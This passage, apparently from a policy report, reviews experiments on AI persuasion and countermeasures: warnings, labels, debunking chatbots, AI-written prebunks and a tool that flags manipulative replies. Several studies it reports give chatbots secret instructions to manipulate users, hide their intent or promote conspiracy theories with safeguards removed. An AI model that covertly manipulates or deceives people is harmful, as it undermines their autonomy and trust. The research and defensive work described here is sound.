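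Looking partisan is the harder problem. Most of the Russian content before the midterms targeted Democrats, according to the New York Times report that Austin quotes, so accurate corrections would mostly have helped one party. In Texas, the state officials who would usually respond also had a conflict of interest. Talarico's opponent, Ken Paxton, was the state's attorney general, as Jackson notes in *Democrat James Talarico flips Texas Senate seat in historic upset* (2026). A statement from his office debunking the video might have been the most persuasive correction available, since it would have gone against his own interest. The officials who did speak on the record were Democrats defending members of their own party.

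The US government has already lost much of its ability to respond because of this dispute. Type Investigations (2026) describes the closure of the State Department office that countered foreign disinformation. Secretary of State Marco Rubio celebrated the closure as the end of "government-sponsored censorship". In *Officials see gaps in election communications as AI makes foreign influence easier*, published a week before the Talarico video, DiMolfetta (2026) reported that cooperation between the federal government and its state and industry partners was weakening.

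A protocol can reduce the suspicion if all the parties accept its rules before anyone knows whom the next fake will target. It must also limit what it covers. NPR's *Russia steps up election influence efforts in final stretch of midterms* (2026) describes fabricated claims, manipulated celebrity videos and posts impersonating news outlets circulating at once, and officials who tried to rebut every one would soon be commenting on the campaign daily. Canada's panel can act on a foreign fabrication without judging anyone's policies, but it has no role when a chatbot makes a lawful, mostly accurate but one-sided case to a single voter, because an official who tried to correct it would be campaigning for the other side.

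## Generic warnings shown just before an AI conversation

A general warning about how chatbots can behave needn't mention immigration or any other issue, so an election body could issue one and stay neutral. Experiments by Orchinik and Rand suggest that such a warning can protect some people despite being vague. These experiments are the strongest evidence against the fourth premise.

### Two experiments with a 57-word warning

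The warning states that language models can sound confident without being accurate or balanced, and that they may emphasize one side of an issue. It adds that they can make mistakes unintentionally, but that someone can also "prompt" them to persuade or manipulate. Participants gave their views on a topic, either read the warning or were not shown it, chatted with an AI for at least three exchanges, and gave their views again.

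In the first experiment, 1,992 Americans discussed housing policy with GPT-4.1, which used either facts or emotional appeals. The researchers averaged five measures on a 0–100 scale. Four were questions about housing and zoning. For the fifth, participants chose whether $100 would go to a charity that fights gentrification or one that promotes zoning reform. Warned participants moved 1.81 points less towards the chatbot's position than unwarned ones (95% confidence interval 0.74 to 2.89).

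In the second, 1,216 Americans talked to xAI's Grok 4.5 about one of 15 topics, including the minimum wage, the death penalty and background checks for gun buyers. One group read the general warning, and another also learned which side the chatbot would argue. The general warning reduced opinion change by 3.23 points, narrowly missing the usual threshold for statistical significance. The more specific warning reduced it by 3.50 points, narrowly meeting the threshold.

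Pooling both experiments, Orchinik and Rand estimate that warnings cut attitude change by 48.1% (36.8% to 59.5%). The general warning alone cut it by 45.9%. General trust in AI fell by 0.83 points out of 100, which could easily be due to chance, and a true drop of more than about 2.4 points is unlikely.

Naming the chatbot's side made no detectable difference, but a small benefit could have gone unnoticed because each estimate in the second experiment has a margin of error of more than 3 points. The warnings also seemed to work about equally well on every topic, but the evidence for this is limited because only about 27 people per topic read each warning.

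The chatbot nearly always argued against the person's starting view. People who give an extreme answer tend to give a milder one when asked again, even if nobody has tried to persuade them, so part of the movement in the unwarned group was probably not persuasion. This drift affects warned and unwarned people alike, so the comparison between them is still fair, but the percentage of persuasion removed by the warning may be too low. If unwarned people moved 8 points, including 2 from drift, a warning that reduced the movement by 4 points would have removed two-thirds of the persuasion rather than half.

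### Half or a quarter

In points, the cut looks more like a quarter (2.06 of the 8.42 points that unwarned people moved), because the two averages weight the topics differently. Pooling gives more weight to precise estimates, and the housing experiment measured the reduction in points much more precisely, with a margin of error of about 1.1 points against 3.3 for the general warning in the second experiment. Weights usually fall with the square of the margin, so the housing result would count for roughly nine times as much. That explains why the pooled reduction of 2.06 is so close to the housing result of 1.81. Unwarned people moved by very different amounts in different cases, and this kind of pooling weights results more evenly when they vary that much, so the topics count more equally in the 8.42.

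Here is an invented case. Unwarned people move 3 points on housing and 14 points on another topic, and the warning halves both. Housing gets 90% of the weight in the average reduction, but only half the weight in the average movement:

> average reduction = 0.9 × 1.5 + 0.1 × 7 = 2.05 points
>
> average movement without a warning = (3 + 14) ÷ 2 = 8.5 points

The first number is 24% of the second, even though the warning removed half of the persuasion on both topics, so both published figures can be right. The example doesn't prove that the real warnings worked equally well on each topic, and the 8.42 figure is very uncertain, with an interval from 0.50 to 16.34.

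If a warning's effect grows in proportion to the chatbot's persuasive effect, the percentage is better for estimating how well the warning would work against a stronger or weaker chatbot. The figure in points is better for comparing the warning with another measure tested in points, such as an official rebuttal. A cautious authority can run its calculations with both.

### Who wrote it and what they want

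Many proposed rules would require labels on AI-written text. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) tested such labels on 1,601 Americans in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*. Everyone read a message by GPT-4o supporting one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. Some were told that an expert AI model wrote it, some that a human policy expert did, and some were told nothing about the author.

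The messages raised support by 9.74 points on average. The labels made no significant difference to this effect, though about nine in ten people believed the labels. Compared with no label, the AI label changed the effect by 0.11 points, with an interval from −1.73 to 1.96. Halving the effect would have meant a drop of nearly 5 points, which the experiment would have detected. The word "expert" may have given the AI some authority, and a plainer label might work slightly better.

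Earlier studies were less consistent. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024) describes one in which people judged arguments less persuasive when they were labeled as coming from AI than when the same arguments were labeled as coming from humans. But that study measured what people thought of the arguments, whereas Gallegos and colleagues measured what people thought of the policy.

*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) compares the two kinds of disclosure most directly. In July 2026, 1,500 UK adults chatted with a version of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 that was given the information prompt from the Levers study and argued for one of 60 policies. One group saw no label. A second saw the EU's "AI generated" badge before the chat and a banner throughout it. The third saw the same badge and also read that the chatbot was instructed to change their opinion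 and would not admit to persuading them. This group also saw which position the chatbot would argue for and its instructions word for word.

| What participants saw | Average shift (0–100 scale) |
|---|---|
| No label | 12.6 points |
| AI label | 13.1 points |
| AI label, intent and instructions | 6.3 points |

The label failed because it gave people information they already had. In every group, 98–99% said they had talked to an AI, and nearly 30% of those who saw no label remembered seeing one. People did not already know the chatbot's intent, which the longer disclosure revealed. That disclosure also included the method and the instruction to conceal, so it is impossible to tell which part mattered.

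This disclosure reduced the AI's persuasive effect by more than 6 points. That is three times the pooled reduction in the American experiments but a similar share of the total effect, which gives some support for measuring reductions as percentages. The similar shares also suggest that a general warning works about as well as a full account of one chatbot's instructions, although the two studies used different models, countries and issues.

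### Why a warning about motives helps

The marketing researchers Marian Friestad and Peter Wright proposed in 1994 that people develop "persuasion knowledge", an understanding of what persuaders want and how they try to get it. Once someone recognizes a persuader's motive, they treat what they hear as a pitch and look for its weak points. On this theory, a disclosure helps only if it reveals a motive people hadn't already recognized.

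*Forewarned and Forearmed* (Wood and Quinn, 2003) pooled 17 psychology studies, most from the 1960s to the 1990s, in which researchers warned some participants that a persuasive message was coming. Warned participants ended up 0.38 standard deviations less favourable to the message's position than those who received the message without a warning.

The details suggest that warnings work by making people argue back:

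- When people did an unrelated task between the warning and the message, the protection disappeared (three studies).
- When they wrote down their thoughts first, it rose to 0.64 standard deviations (three studies).
- On topics that affected them directly, such as a new exam at their own university, it was 0.92. On topics that didn't, it was 0.01 (six studies).

Warnings that revealed only an intent to persuade worked as well as those that also gave the topic and position, with effects of 0.45 and 0.39 respectively. This fits Orchinik and Rand's finding that naming the chatbot's side had no detectable additional effect.

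Leaving the position out of the warning may have a small advantage. Wood and Quinn also pooled studies that measured attitudes after the warning but before the message. People who had been told the position moved towards it by 0.37 standard deviations, apparently so that they wouldn't feel gullible later. Warnings that gave only the topic had no such effect, though just three small studies tested this. The shift disappeared if the researchers cancelled the message, so a mass advert that names the claim a chatbot will promote probably does little lasting harm to people who never use the chatbot.

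People who chat with an AI seem to respond similarly. In the UK experiment, those who knew the chatbot's intent reported looking harder for flaws in its arguments, by about half a point on a seven-point scale. They were hardly any angrier than the others and wrote slightly more messages. The researchers asked these questions after measuring attitudes, so the results fit the theory but don't prove that arguing back caused the resistance.

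Warnings can make people more resistant to persuasion, but they don't fully prevent it. In the older studies, warned people still moved 0.21 standard deviations further than people who received neither a warning nor a message, and informed users in the UK moved 6.3 points.

### Warnings that made little difference

Carrella and colleagues put pop-ups on political adverts that matched the reader's personality. The final version told people that the advert seemed to use a style tailored to them, probably because of psychological microtargeting. Across three experiments with 1,767 people, the pop-ups had no meaningful effect on how persuasive people found the adverts, although the experiments were large enough to detect a drop of 5%. A possible explanation from persuasion-knowledge theory is that everyone already knows a political advert is trying to persuade them, so the pop-up only added information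 about its style.

In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026), people chose an eBook with help from a chatbot that promoted a randomly selected fifth of the catalogue. Without a warning, 61.2% chose a promoted book. When people were warned that the chatbot would promote some books and saw a "Sponsored" label on each of them, 55.5% did, a drop that could be due to chance. Since about 20% would pick a promoted book at random, the drop amounts to roughly a seventh of the chatbot's influence.

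Someone choosing between unfamiliar books has no opinion to defend, and a sponsored book may be just as enjoyable as any other. This resembles the older studies in which warnings did nothing on topics of little consequence. Public authorities' warnings may also fail when a voter asks about an obscure ballot measure or a patient asks about an unfamiliar drug, because they may not have an opinion to defend either. But participants in the UK experiment rated the importance of their issue at only about 43 out of 100, and learning of the chatbot's intent still halved its effect.

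Warnings also failed when the AI wasn't openly arguing with people. In *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues*, 2,582 people wrote about public issues while an AI offered slanted suggestions for finishing their sentences. Their attitudes shifted towards the position the suggestions favoured. Some heard beforehand that the AI would be biased and others heard it afterwards, but "nothing helped", Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, told Scientific American. This may be because people find it hard to argue against a sentence they have already accepted as their own.

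### Accurate advice loses too

None of the experiments that halved persuasion tested whether people also became less willing to accept good advice. Unchanged trust in AI doesn't rule this out, because someone can trust AI in general as much as before and still discount what it says in a particular conversation.

The closest evidence comes from *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026). In the study, 2,144 Americans each talked to GPT-4.1 about a claim they had agreed with but most academic economists reject, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves. The researchers told the chatbot to argue for the economists' view without deceiving anyone. Among participants who saw no warning, agreement with the misconception fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4.

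Some participants first read that the chatbot's training data favoured the party they opposed, which weakened the correction by 23%. A stronger version, which added facts and a photo linking OpenAI's chief executive to that party, weakened it by 28% and slightly reduced trust in AI. Among people who had strongly believed the misconception, the share who completely reversed their view fell from 34.4% to 22.1%. As in the UK experiment, people who read the stronger warning argued more and did not withdraw.

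Another group read that AI systems can be biased despite efforts to balance them, and that people should treat them as helpful tools, not the final word. Both partisan warnings weakened the correction significantly more than this general warning did, so an authority has good reason to keep politics out of its warning. But the general warning didn't mention that someone might instruct an AI to persuade, which may be what makes a warning effective.

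The value of a public warning depends on the advice people usually get. Suppose chatbots make nine accurate cases for a vaccine for every misleading case against it. If each conversation moves opinion by 8 points and a warning on all of them halves every effect, then over ten conversations the warning prevents 4 points of misleading persuasion but also 36 points of accurate persuasion. Warnings make more sense on chatbots that are likely to be built to persuade, such as a campaign's, than on every health question.

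### How many users see the warning

Suppose that 5% of a population has a persuasive conversation, and that each of them moves 8.42 points, the average for unwarned people in the American experiments. The average shift across the whole population is 0.05 × 8.42 = 0.42 points. A warning changes this as follows:

> population shift = 0.05 × 8.42 × (1 − share of users warned × share of persuasion removed)

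The table uses both of the pooled estimates. The 7.5% is the share of listed accounts that probably saw the prebunking advert on X.

| Share of users who see the warning | If it removes 48.1% | If it removes 2.06 points |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.42 | 0.42 |
| 7.5% | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| 50% | 0.32 | 0.37 |
| 100% | 0.22 | 0.32 |

At 7.5% coverage, the warning removes only 3.6% of the total persuasion (0.075 × 0.481). A warning that reached every user would achieve the same by cutting each person's attitude change by 3.6%. An authority that can improve either the wording of a warning or its placement should therefore improve the placement.

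The calculation makes several assumptions:

- The persuader pushes everyone in the same direction. In the experiments, the chatbots argued against each person's own view, so across a whole population many of the shifts would cancel out.
- People who see the warning are as easy to persuade as those who don't, and they still go on to have the conversation.
- All 8.42 points are persuasion, with no allowance for drift or for fading afterwards.
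- The warning works as well in everyday life as it does in a survey where people have to read it.

The 5% figure is probably too high as well. Velez and colleagues found that persuasive conversations rarely arise naturally, even when a chatbot looks for chances to persuade. A lower figure would reduce every number in the table by the same proportion, so the ratios between rows would not change.

The 7.5% row also favours the advert by assuming that people see the warning just before they chat. Someone who saw it on social media a week earlier may have forgotten it.

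At least for political conversations, the fourth premise therefore seems wrong that a generic message must be too weak and that 57 words are too few. The remaining problem is delivery. Everyone can get the same text, but each person needs to see it as the conversation begins, and the chatbot's operator controls that screen.

### Delay, repetition and an official sender

Nobody has published a test of how long the effect of a warning about AI persuasion lasts. Wood and Quinn's review included only warnings given within 15 minutes of the message. In three of the studies they reviewed, people filled in a short questionnaire after the warning and waited 5–10 minutes for the message, and the warning had no detectable effect. But in three studies on topics that mattered to participants, a delay of 2–10 minutes strengthened resistance, presumably because people used the time to prepare. Neither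 result is much evidence about the effect of an advert seen days earlier. Researchers could test how long the effect lasts by randomly varying the gap between the warning and the conversation from a minute to a week.

Repetition is a bigger problem for a warning that appears in every chat. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr accept that the effect may weaken as people get used to the disclosure. Only about half a percent of US conversations with Claude are about politics, so a warning about political persuasion would almost always be irrelevant, and users would soon learn to close it without reading it. They would see it less often if it appeared only in political conversations or when software detected an attempt to persuade.

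Participants in these experiments read the warning inside a university's survey. Some may have taken it as a hint that the researchers wanted them to resist, and reported less change than they felt. None of the experiments tested a warning from a government. Naming the European Commission as the source of prebunks and debunks made no significant difference on average, but those messages were about articles on climate and vaccines. Voters may be more suspicious of a government that warns them about persuasive chatbots while its own ministers are running for re-election.

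## Answering with conversation, tailored facts and live assistance

The fifth premise of the pessimistic argument is that authorities have no better means than generic messages. One alternative is to answer people individually, as the persuader does. This idea took hold in 2024, when Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand published *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*. They asked Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and explain why, then had a chatbot argue against those reasons. Belief fell by 0.79 standard deviations in one experiment and 1.15 in the other, and the effect lasted at least two months.

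### Why the conversations work

Earlier attempts to correct conspiracy theories mostly had modest effects, which often vanished among committed believers. *Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026) repeated the conversation with 1,290 believers, changing one feature at a time to find out what the chatbot did differently.

| Version of the conversation | Average fall in belief (0–100 scale) |
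|---|---|
| Standard debunking | 10.9 points |
| Chatbot told to inform, not persuade | 11.6 |
| Chatbot told to keep replies short | 13.8 |
| Participants told it was a debate | 11.9 |
| Participants told it would try to change their minds | 9.1 |
| Chatbot told to persuade without facts or reasoning | 3.8 |

Only the chatbot that could not use facts and reasoning did detectably worse. The experiment could reliably detect only differences of about 6 points or more, so some of the other changes may have small effects. The chatbot with short replies made about 18 factual claims per conversation instead of 26 and did not do detectably worse, which suggests that extra facts eventually stop helping.

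A second experiment, with 903 people and a newer model, tested whether the back-and-forth was necessary. A full conversation lowered belief by 14.6 points, a single reply to what the person had written by 11.8, and an unrelated chat by 1.4. After adjusting for starting beliefs, Costello and colleagues estimate that the single reply kept 79% of the conversation's effect, with an interval from 58% to 101%.

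The AI wrote that reply to answer one person's stated reasons, so it wasn't a mass message. But a single reply like this is much easier for an authority to provide than an open-ended chat. A health agency could put a box on its website where people type what worries them about a vaccine and get one sourced answer.

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr halved a UK chatbot's effect by disclosing its aim. An honest debunker seems to lose less of its effect when it is open about its aim, perhaps because their disclosure also revealed that the chatbot had been instructed to hide the persuasion. But the evidence is imprecise, and telling people about the debunker's aim could have reduced its effect by up to 6 points or increased it by up to 2.

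Even the full conversation left most believers believing. Of those who started above the midpoint of the scale, 23% ended below it.

### Before the facts are in

A chatbot can draw on decades of rebuttals to well-known conspiracy theories, but an authority often has to respond within days of an event, when there is little to cite. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (Costello, Rabb and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments run in that early period, one after the attempted assassination of Donald Trump in July 2024 and one after the assassination of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025.

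A debunking conversation lowered people's belief in their own theory by 7.0 points after the Trump shooting and 7.5 points after the Kirk shooting, compared with an unrelated chat. For other participants, reading a list of the known facts lowered belief by only about 1 point.

The public knew almost nothing about the motives of the man who shot at Trump. In those conversations, the chatbot used less evidence than it had with older theories. It relied more on arguments for waiting, questions about what would count as proof, and advice to look for credible sources. Real chatbots could have answered similarly on the first day of the fabricated video about James Talarico, but several repeated the accusation instead.

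The fact list was a weak comparison because it gave information without arguing against anything. A written rebuttal of the three or four most popular theories might have worked much better, and an authority could send the same one to everybody.

The evidence is mixed on whether debunking conspiracy theories about one event affects beliefs about later ones. Two months after the first shooting, a man was charged with a second attempt to kill Trump. People who had taken part in the debunking conversation had about half the odds of thinking that most people would never learn the truth about it. After the Kirk experiment, Costello and colleagues found no effect on conspiracy beliefs about a later attack on a Michigan church, but general belief in conspiracy theories was 3.3 points lower.

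### The same tool in reverse

A chatbot can also promote a conspiracy theory. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) recruited 3,996 Americans who were unsure about a theory and randomly assigned each to a chatbot that argued for or against it. Three of the four experiments used versions of GPT-4o.

| Version of GPT-4o | Arguing for the theory | Arguing against it |
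|---|---|---|
| Safeguards removed | +13.6 points | −12.1 points |
| Standard | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| Standard, told to use only accurate information | +4.6 | −11.0 |

When the chatbot was free to lie, promoting a theory raised belief in it about as much as debunking lowered it. Requiring accuracy made little difference to debunking but removed about two-thirds of the effect of promotion, partly because the chatbot sometimes ended up arguing against the theory it was supposed to promote. Promotion could still do harm under this rule, since a chatbot can mislead people by arranging true facts. Even the most accurate quarter of the promoting conversations raised belief by 5 to 12 points, depending on the experiment.

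When told to promote a theory in the fourth experiment, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 raised belief in it by 16 to 23 points. GPT-5.2 mostly refused or argued against the theory, and belief fell by 14 points.

The researchers then told people that the AI had misled them and used a second conversation to rebut its false claims. In the first experiment, this lowered belief by 19.2 points, which more than reversed the effect of the misleading conversation and left belief 5.8 points below where it had started.

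The test was very favourable to the correction, however. It came immediately, it addressed exactly what the first chatbot had claimed, and everyone in the misled group received it. An authority wouldn't know who had talked to a misleading chatbot or what it had told them. If one in ten of the people it misled had an equally effective corrective conversation, the average shift would be:

> 0.9 × 13.6 − 0.1 × 5.8 = 11.7 points

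That is only 14% less than the original 13.6, even though the correction worked perfectly for everyone who received it.

### Prebunks written as fast as rumours

Writing a good prebunk takes an expert some time, because it has to explain a false claim clearly without making it convincing. Researchers at the California Institute of Technology (Caltech), Washington University in St. Louis and Cambridge have automated most of that work for election rumours. Linegar, Sinclair and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Generalizable AI-Assisted Misinformation Inoculation*, describe three steps:

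1. The researchers gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet an article promoting a rumour about voter fraud, a set of official facts about election security, and instructions for writing a prebunk.
2. People with experience of writing prebunks reviewed the result, and the researchers revised the instructions until the article needed no edits.
3. They reused the finished instructions and the official facts for other rumours, changing only the article that promoted the rumour.

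In August 2024, the researchers tested the prebunks on 4,293 registered US voters. Each person read either a prebunk or an article about remote work, and then a lightly edited article from the news site Breitbart that promoted one of five rumours. Belief in the rumour rose from 4.89 to 5.32 on a 0–10 scale among people who had not read a prebunk, and went from 4.85 to 4.78 among those who had. The difference of about half a point, or 0.23 standard deviations, shrank over the next week but remained detectable. Prebunks also raised confidence in the national vote count by 0.19 points, but that effect was gone a week later.

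The prebunk helped most against the articles that were most persuasive without it. An article about errors in voter rolls raised belief by 1.01 points without a prebunk and 0.05 points with one. An article about vote totals shifting after election day did not raise belief on average, so there was no increase for its prebunk to prevent.

The researchers conclude that prebunks written without human review were as effective as those that had it, but the comparison is weak. They compared effects across different rumours, so any effect of human review is mixed up with how persuasive each rumour was. They also had no prebunks written entirely by people. In *Using AI to fight election misinformation works, WashU research finds* (Savat, 2026), the same researchers call human experts essential for developing and refining such messages.

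The system tailors its articles to the rumour, not to the reader, so they are still mass messages. It makes them faster to write but doesn't make people more likely to read them. It also needs an example of the rumour, which means somebody has already published it, and reliable facts to rebut it. An authority may lack either one. For the accusation against Talarico, no such facts were available until a reporter reached the real former pupil.

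A later experiment, *AI-Authored Prebunking Against Election Rumors* (Linegar, Sinclair and colleagues, 2026), turned the prebunks into a conversation. It involved 5,432 voters in the last two weeks before the 2024 election. About nine in ten used a chatbot, and the rest read an article with much the same content. Taken together, the two formats reduced belief in the assigned rumours by 0.32 points, and by 0.20 points when the researchers asked again after the election. They worked about equally well for Democrats, independents and Republicans, and also reduced belief in rumours that weren't in the prebunk.

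The chatbot countered rumours about as well as the article did, but so few people read the article that the researchers could have missed a modest difference. This fits the finding that a single reply has most of the effect of a conversation. The article is the better choice for an election office because staff can check every word before anyone sees it.

Caltech's *Using AI to Thwart Election Misinformation* reports that the team has released a public demonstration of the article writer and is working with state officials on chatbots that answer questions about each state's election laws. Those chatbots would mainly inform people who already have a question, which is easier than changing minds.

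### Labels that appear during the chat

An authority could also help people while they talk to someone else's chatbot. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026) built DISARM, an interface that points out manipulation as it happens. After the third reply, a notice warns the user that the chatbot could be manipulative, and a short tutorial follows. From then on, a small tag under each suspect reply labels the pressure as emotional, cognitive or social. Clicking on the reply highlights the phrase, names the tactic, such as flattery or false scarcity, and explains the hidden aim it may serve. A summary tracks the whole conversation.

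The researchers tested DISARM on 488 Americans who asked an AI for advice on a topic such as managing money. The AI had secret instructions to steer them towards something harmful, for example high-risk financial decisions. People moved 15.3 points towards the AI's aim on a 100-point scale without DISARM and 3.3 points with it, a 78% reduction.

DISARM shows people where the persuasion is and keeps doing so as the chatbot changes tactics, whereas a one-time warning leaves them to spot it themselves. That may explain why its 78% reduction is well above the roughly 50% reductions from general warnings and from disclosing a chatbot's instructions. But these figures come from studies with different topics and persuaders. DISARM also includes a one-time warning and reveals the hidden aim, and Smith and colleagues tested everything together, so the tags might add a lot or very little. A further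 trial could settle this by giving one group only the opening notice.

Using the interface takes more effort than reading a 57-word warning. In a pilot with 12 people, an earlier version listed every tactic in a permanent side panel, which participants found overwhelming and rarely used. The final version interrupts users once and makes everything else optional. Even so, about 40% of users' messages showed no resistance, and fewer than 5% challenged the AI's motives.

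It is unknown how much misplaced distrust the tags cause, because every participant talked to a manipulative AI and had good reason to distrust it. Average trust in its intentions fell from 5.0 to 3.5 on a seven-point scale, an improvement in this case. A trial with an honest chatbot would show whether people who see occasional false tags also reject good advice.

False labels would be common in practice. In the experiment, the labels came from the AI's plan, which recorded the tactic it had chosen before it wrote each reply. No outsider would have that plan. When two researchers labelled 100 replies from the text alone, they agreed only moderately, and an AI classifier agreed with them barely more often than chance.

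Suppose a much better detector catches 90% of manipulative conversations and wrongly flags 5% of honest ones. If 1% of 10,000 conversations are manipulative, it flags 90 of those and 495 honest ones, so about 85% of its warnings are false. That share is lower on services where manipulation is common, which makes such a tool better suited to a campaign's chatbot or a companion app than to a general assistant.

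DISARM also shares a weakness with technique-based prebunking, because a one-sided set of true facts might earn few tags.

### Should a government run its own persuader?

Debunking conversations work, so a government might want to offer them under its own name. For that to counter AI persuasion, the people who most need the chat have to open it, and the chatbot has to compete with persuasive AI while telling the truth. It also has to handle personal data lawfully, and someone outside the government has to be able to check it.

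Getting people to use a chatbot is the biggest practical obstacle. In the second election experiment by Linegar and colleagues, 31% of the people assigned to the chatbot sent it fewer than three messages, even though they were members of a survey panel who had agreed to take part. When a campaign texted strangers in Wisconsin, about 1% replied. Someone who thinks the government is hiding the truth about a vaccine has an extra reason to ignore an invitation from the health ministry.

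Distrust may matter less once people start talking to a government chatbot. Pooling three experiments, Costello and colleagues found that debunking still lowered belief by 10.7 points among people with relatively low trust in AI. But distrust of AI is different from distrust of the state, and none of these experiments presented the chatbot as the government's. A simple trial could vary the name at the top of the invitation and measure how many people start the chat and how much their beliefs change.

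Having to tell the truth makes an authority only slightly less persuasive when the facts favour its position. Under the accuracy rule, GPT-4o's debunking moved belief almost as far as the unrestricted versions did when they promoted a theory. But a government can't use accuracy alone to choose a side on immigration levels or tax rates, and a state chatbot that argued for one would be campaigning with public money.

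Using personal data raises a legal problem for very little benefit. In 2023 the European Commission ran adverts on X for its proposed law against child sexual abuse material, targeting them by people's apparent political and religious interests. The EU's data protection supervisor reprimanded the Commission in December 2024 for processing such sensitive data unlawfully. In the study by Hackenburg and colleagues, a profile added less than half a point to political persuasion, so a government chatbot can simply respond to what people type.

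A debunking chat starts by asking people what they believe and why, so a ministry that kept the transcripts would soon have a list of named citizens and their suspicions. People would be right to worry about that. An authority could reduce the risk by requiring no login and deleting each conversation when it ends, but deletion makes it harder to check what the chatbot told people.

The case for a state persuader is weakest on the question of who checks what it says. Anyone can read a government advert and complain about it. In 2015, for example, the US Government Accountability Office found that the Environmental Protection Agency had engaged in covert propaganda by writing a social media message that supporters posted without naming the agency as its author. But a chatbot gives each person a different answer in private, so no critic sees them all.

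A chatbot built to debunk false claims would also be easy to repurpose for spreading them. In experiments by Costello and colleagues, a single change of instructions made the same model promote conspiracy theories about as effectively as it debunked them. Users were unlikely to notice a problem, since they rated the promoting chatbot's arguments as stronger than the debunking one's and their trust in AI rose more after talking to it.

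A government's official account of the facts can also change. The prebunks by Linegar and colleagues drew on a "Rumor vs. Reality" page run by CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, and that page is no longer available. In an interview for *How AI Is Reshaping Election Information Ahead of the 2026 US Midterms* (Hendrix, 2026), Larry Norden of the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, accused the current administration of spreading falsehoods about elections. He also reported that many local election officials no longer trust the federal government. Norden is a critic of the administration, but his point applies under any party, because each government inherits the persuasion systems built by the last.

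A narrower service that answers users' questions about checkable matters, such as voting procedures or vaccine side effects, is easier to defend. It would cite its sources and take its facts from a published file, so that outsiders could see when an official changed a fact. Auditors could test it with thousands of invented conversations, without reading real ones, and publish the results. It still would not counter a persuasive chatbot that argues for a lawful political opinion.

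### Doctors, officials and neighbours

An authority can also equip people who already have an audience. A doctor doesn't need to advertise to get a patient's attention during an appointment, and can answer the patient's own objection. Evidence may work just as well when it seems to come from a person. Costello and colleagues cite an experiment in which AI-written debunking still reduced conspiracy beliefs when participants thought they were talking to a human expert.

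Giving human persuaders evidence may not be enough, though. The elite debaters who trained against an AI gained only about a point, even though they could study what it would have written. A busy doctor will have less time to prepare.

Trials in ordinary clinics also suggest that a longer talk is not necessarily better. In *Announcements Versus Conversations to Improve HPV Vaccination Coverage* (2017), Brewer and colleagues randomly assigned 30 clinics in North Carolina to one of two kinds of one-hour training or to none. Some staff learned to announce briefly that a child was due for the vaccine, and others learned to have an open-ended discussion with parents. After six months, vaccination of 11- and 12-year-olds had risen 5.4 percentage points more in the clinics trained in announcements than in the untrained ones. There was no detectable difference between the clinics trained in conversation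 and the untrained ones.

Most of those parents were probably already willing to vaccinate, like the people who respond to text reminders. Parents whom a chatbot has talked out of a vaccine may need the discussion, but the trial didn't study them separately.

Doctors' opinions can also persuade people outside a medical appointment. In *Communicating doctors' consensus persistently increases COVID-19 vaccinations* (2022), Bartoš and colleagues report that most people in the Czech Republic greatly underestimated how many doctors trusted the vaccines. The most common guess was half, and the true figure was about 90%. Telling a random group the true figure raised vaccination by about 4 percentage points, and the gap lasted for nine months. Everyone in the group got the same short message, so the result is also evidence that a generic message can work when it contains a fact that people care about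 but didn't know.

Doctors and nurses have reached far larger audiences by recording videos. Before Thanksgiving and Christmas in 2020, Breza and colleagues showed Facebook users short videos in which doctors and nurses asked people to stay at home. The adverts reached about 12 million people at Thanksgiving and 23 million at Christmas. *Effects of a large-scale social media advertising campaign on holiday travel and COVID-19 infections* (2021) reports that travel before the holidays fell by about 1 percentage point more in counties where more people saw the videos, and that infections were 3.5% lower in the postcode areas that received them. The trial had no version with a government spokesperson, so it can't show how much it mattered that the speakers were doctors and nurses.

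For community groups, choosing people who are good at spreading news may matter more than choosing the most respected. *Using Gossips to Spread Information* (Banerjee and colleagues, 2019) describes a trial in 521 Indian villages, in which researchers told a few residents about monthly vaccination camps and let them pass the news on. Where neighbours had named those residents as good at spreading news, 22% more children were vaccinated each month than where the researchers had picked residents at random.

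These trials, like those of text reminders, did not include an AI persuader on the other side. In most of them, the main obstacle was that people forgot, didn't know or didn't get round to it. A stronger test would have a chatbot argue with patients and then send some of them to a doctor who had prepared answers to its arguments.

Election offices could prepare in the same way. Betsy Sinclair, one of the researchers behind the prebunking system, told Caltech that local officials are answering "phone call after phone call" about rumours. Each morning, an AI could draft answers to the most common questions for officials to correct and use in those calls.

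## Rules for persuaders, AI developers and platforms

An authority can try to keep a persuasive chatbot from reaching people, weaken it or expose whoever runs it, instead of out-arguing it. Laws, AI developers and platforms offer ways to do all three, so they also bear on the fifth premise, that authorities have no better means than generic messages.

To see how far these measures go, suppose a political party runs a chatbot that argues for its immigration policy. The chatbot tells everyone that it is an AI and has no profile of its users. Everything it claims is true, but it leaves out the evidence for the other side. It is similar to the chatbots that changed opinions most reliably in experiments, yet it does nothing that most people would call cheating.

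Most of the EU's rules are new. Its regulation on political advertising has applied in full since October 2025, according to the European Commission's *Transparency and targeting of political advertising*. In July 2026 the EU amended its AI Act through the Digital Omnibus on AI, which postponed some duties.

| EU rule | What it acts on | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on harmful manipulation by AI | Persuasive strength | 2 February 2025 |
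| Limits on targeting political adverts | Personal data | 10 October 2025 |
| Labels and public records for political adverts | Detection | 10 October 2025 |
| Duty to tell people they are dealing with an AI | Persuasive strength | 2 August 2026 |
| Extra duties for AI intended to influence votes | Strength and detection | 2 December 2027 |

The last of these duties would have started in August 2026 without the amendments. The amendments also gave developers of existing text and image generators until 2 December 2026 to mark their output as AI-generated. They did not delay the duty to tell people that they are dealing with an AI, according to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence* by AKOS, the Slovenian regulator.

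### Personal data

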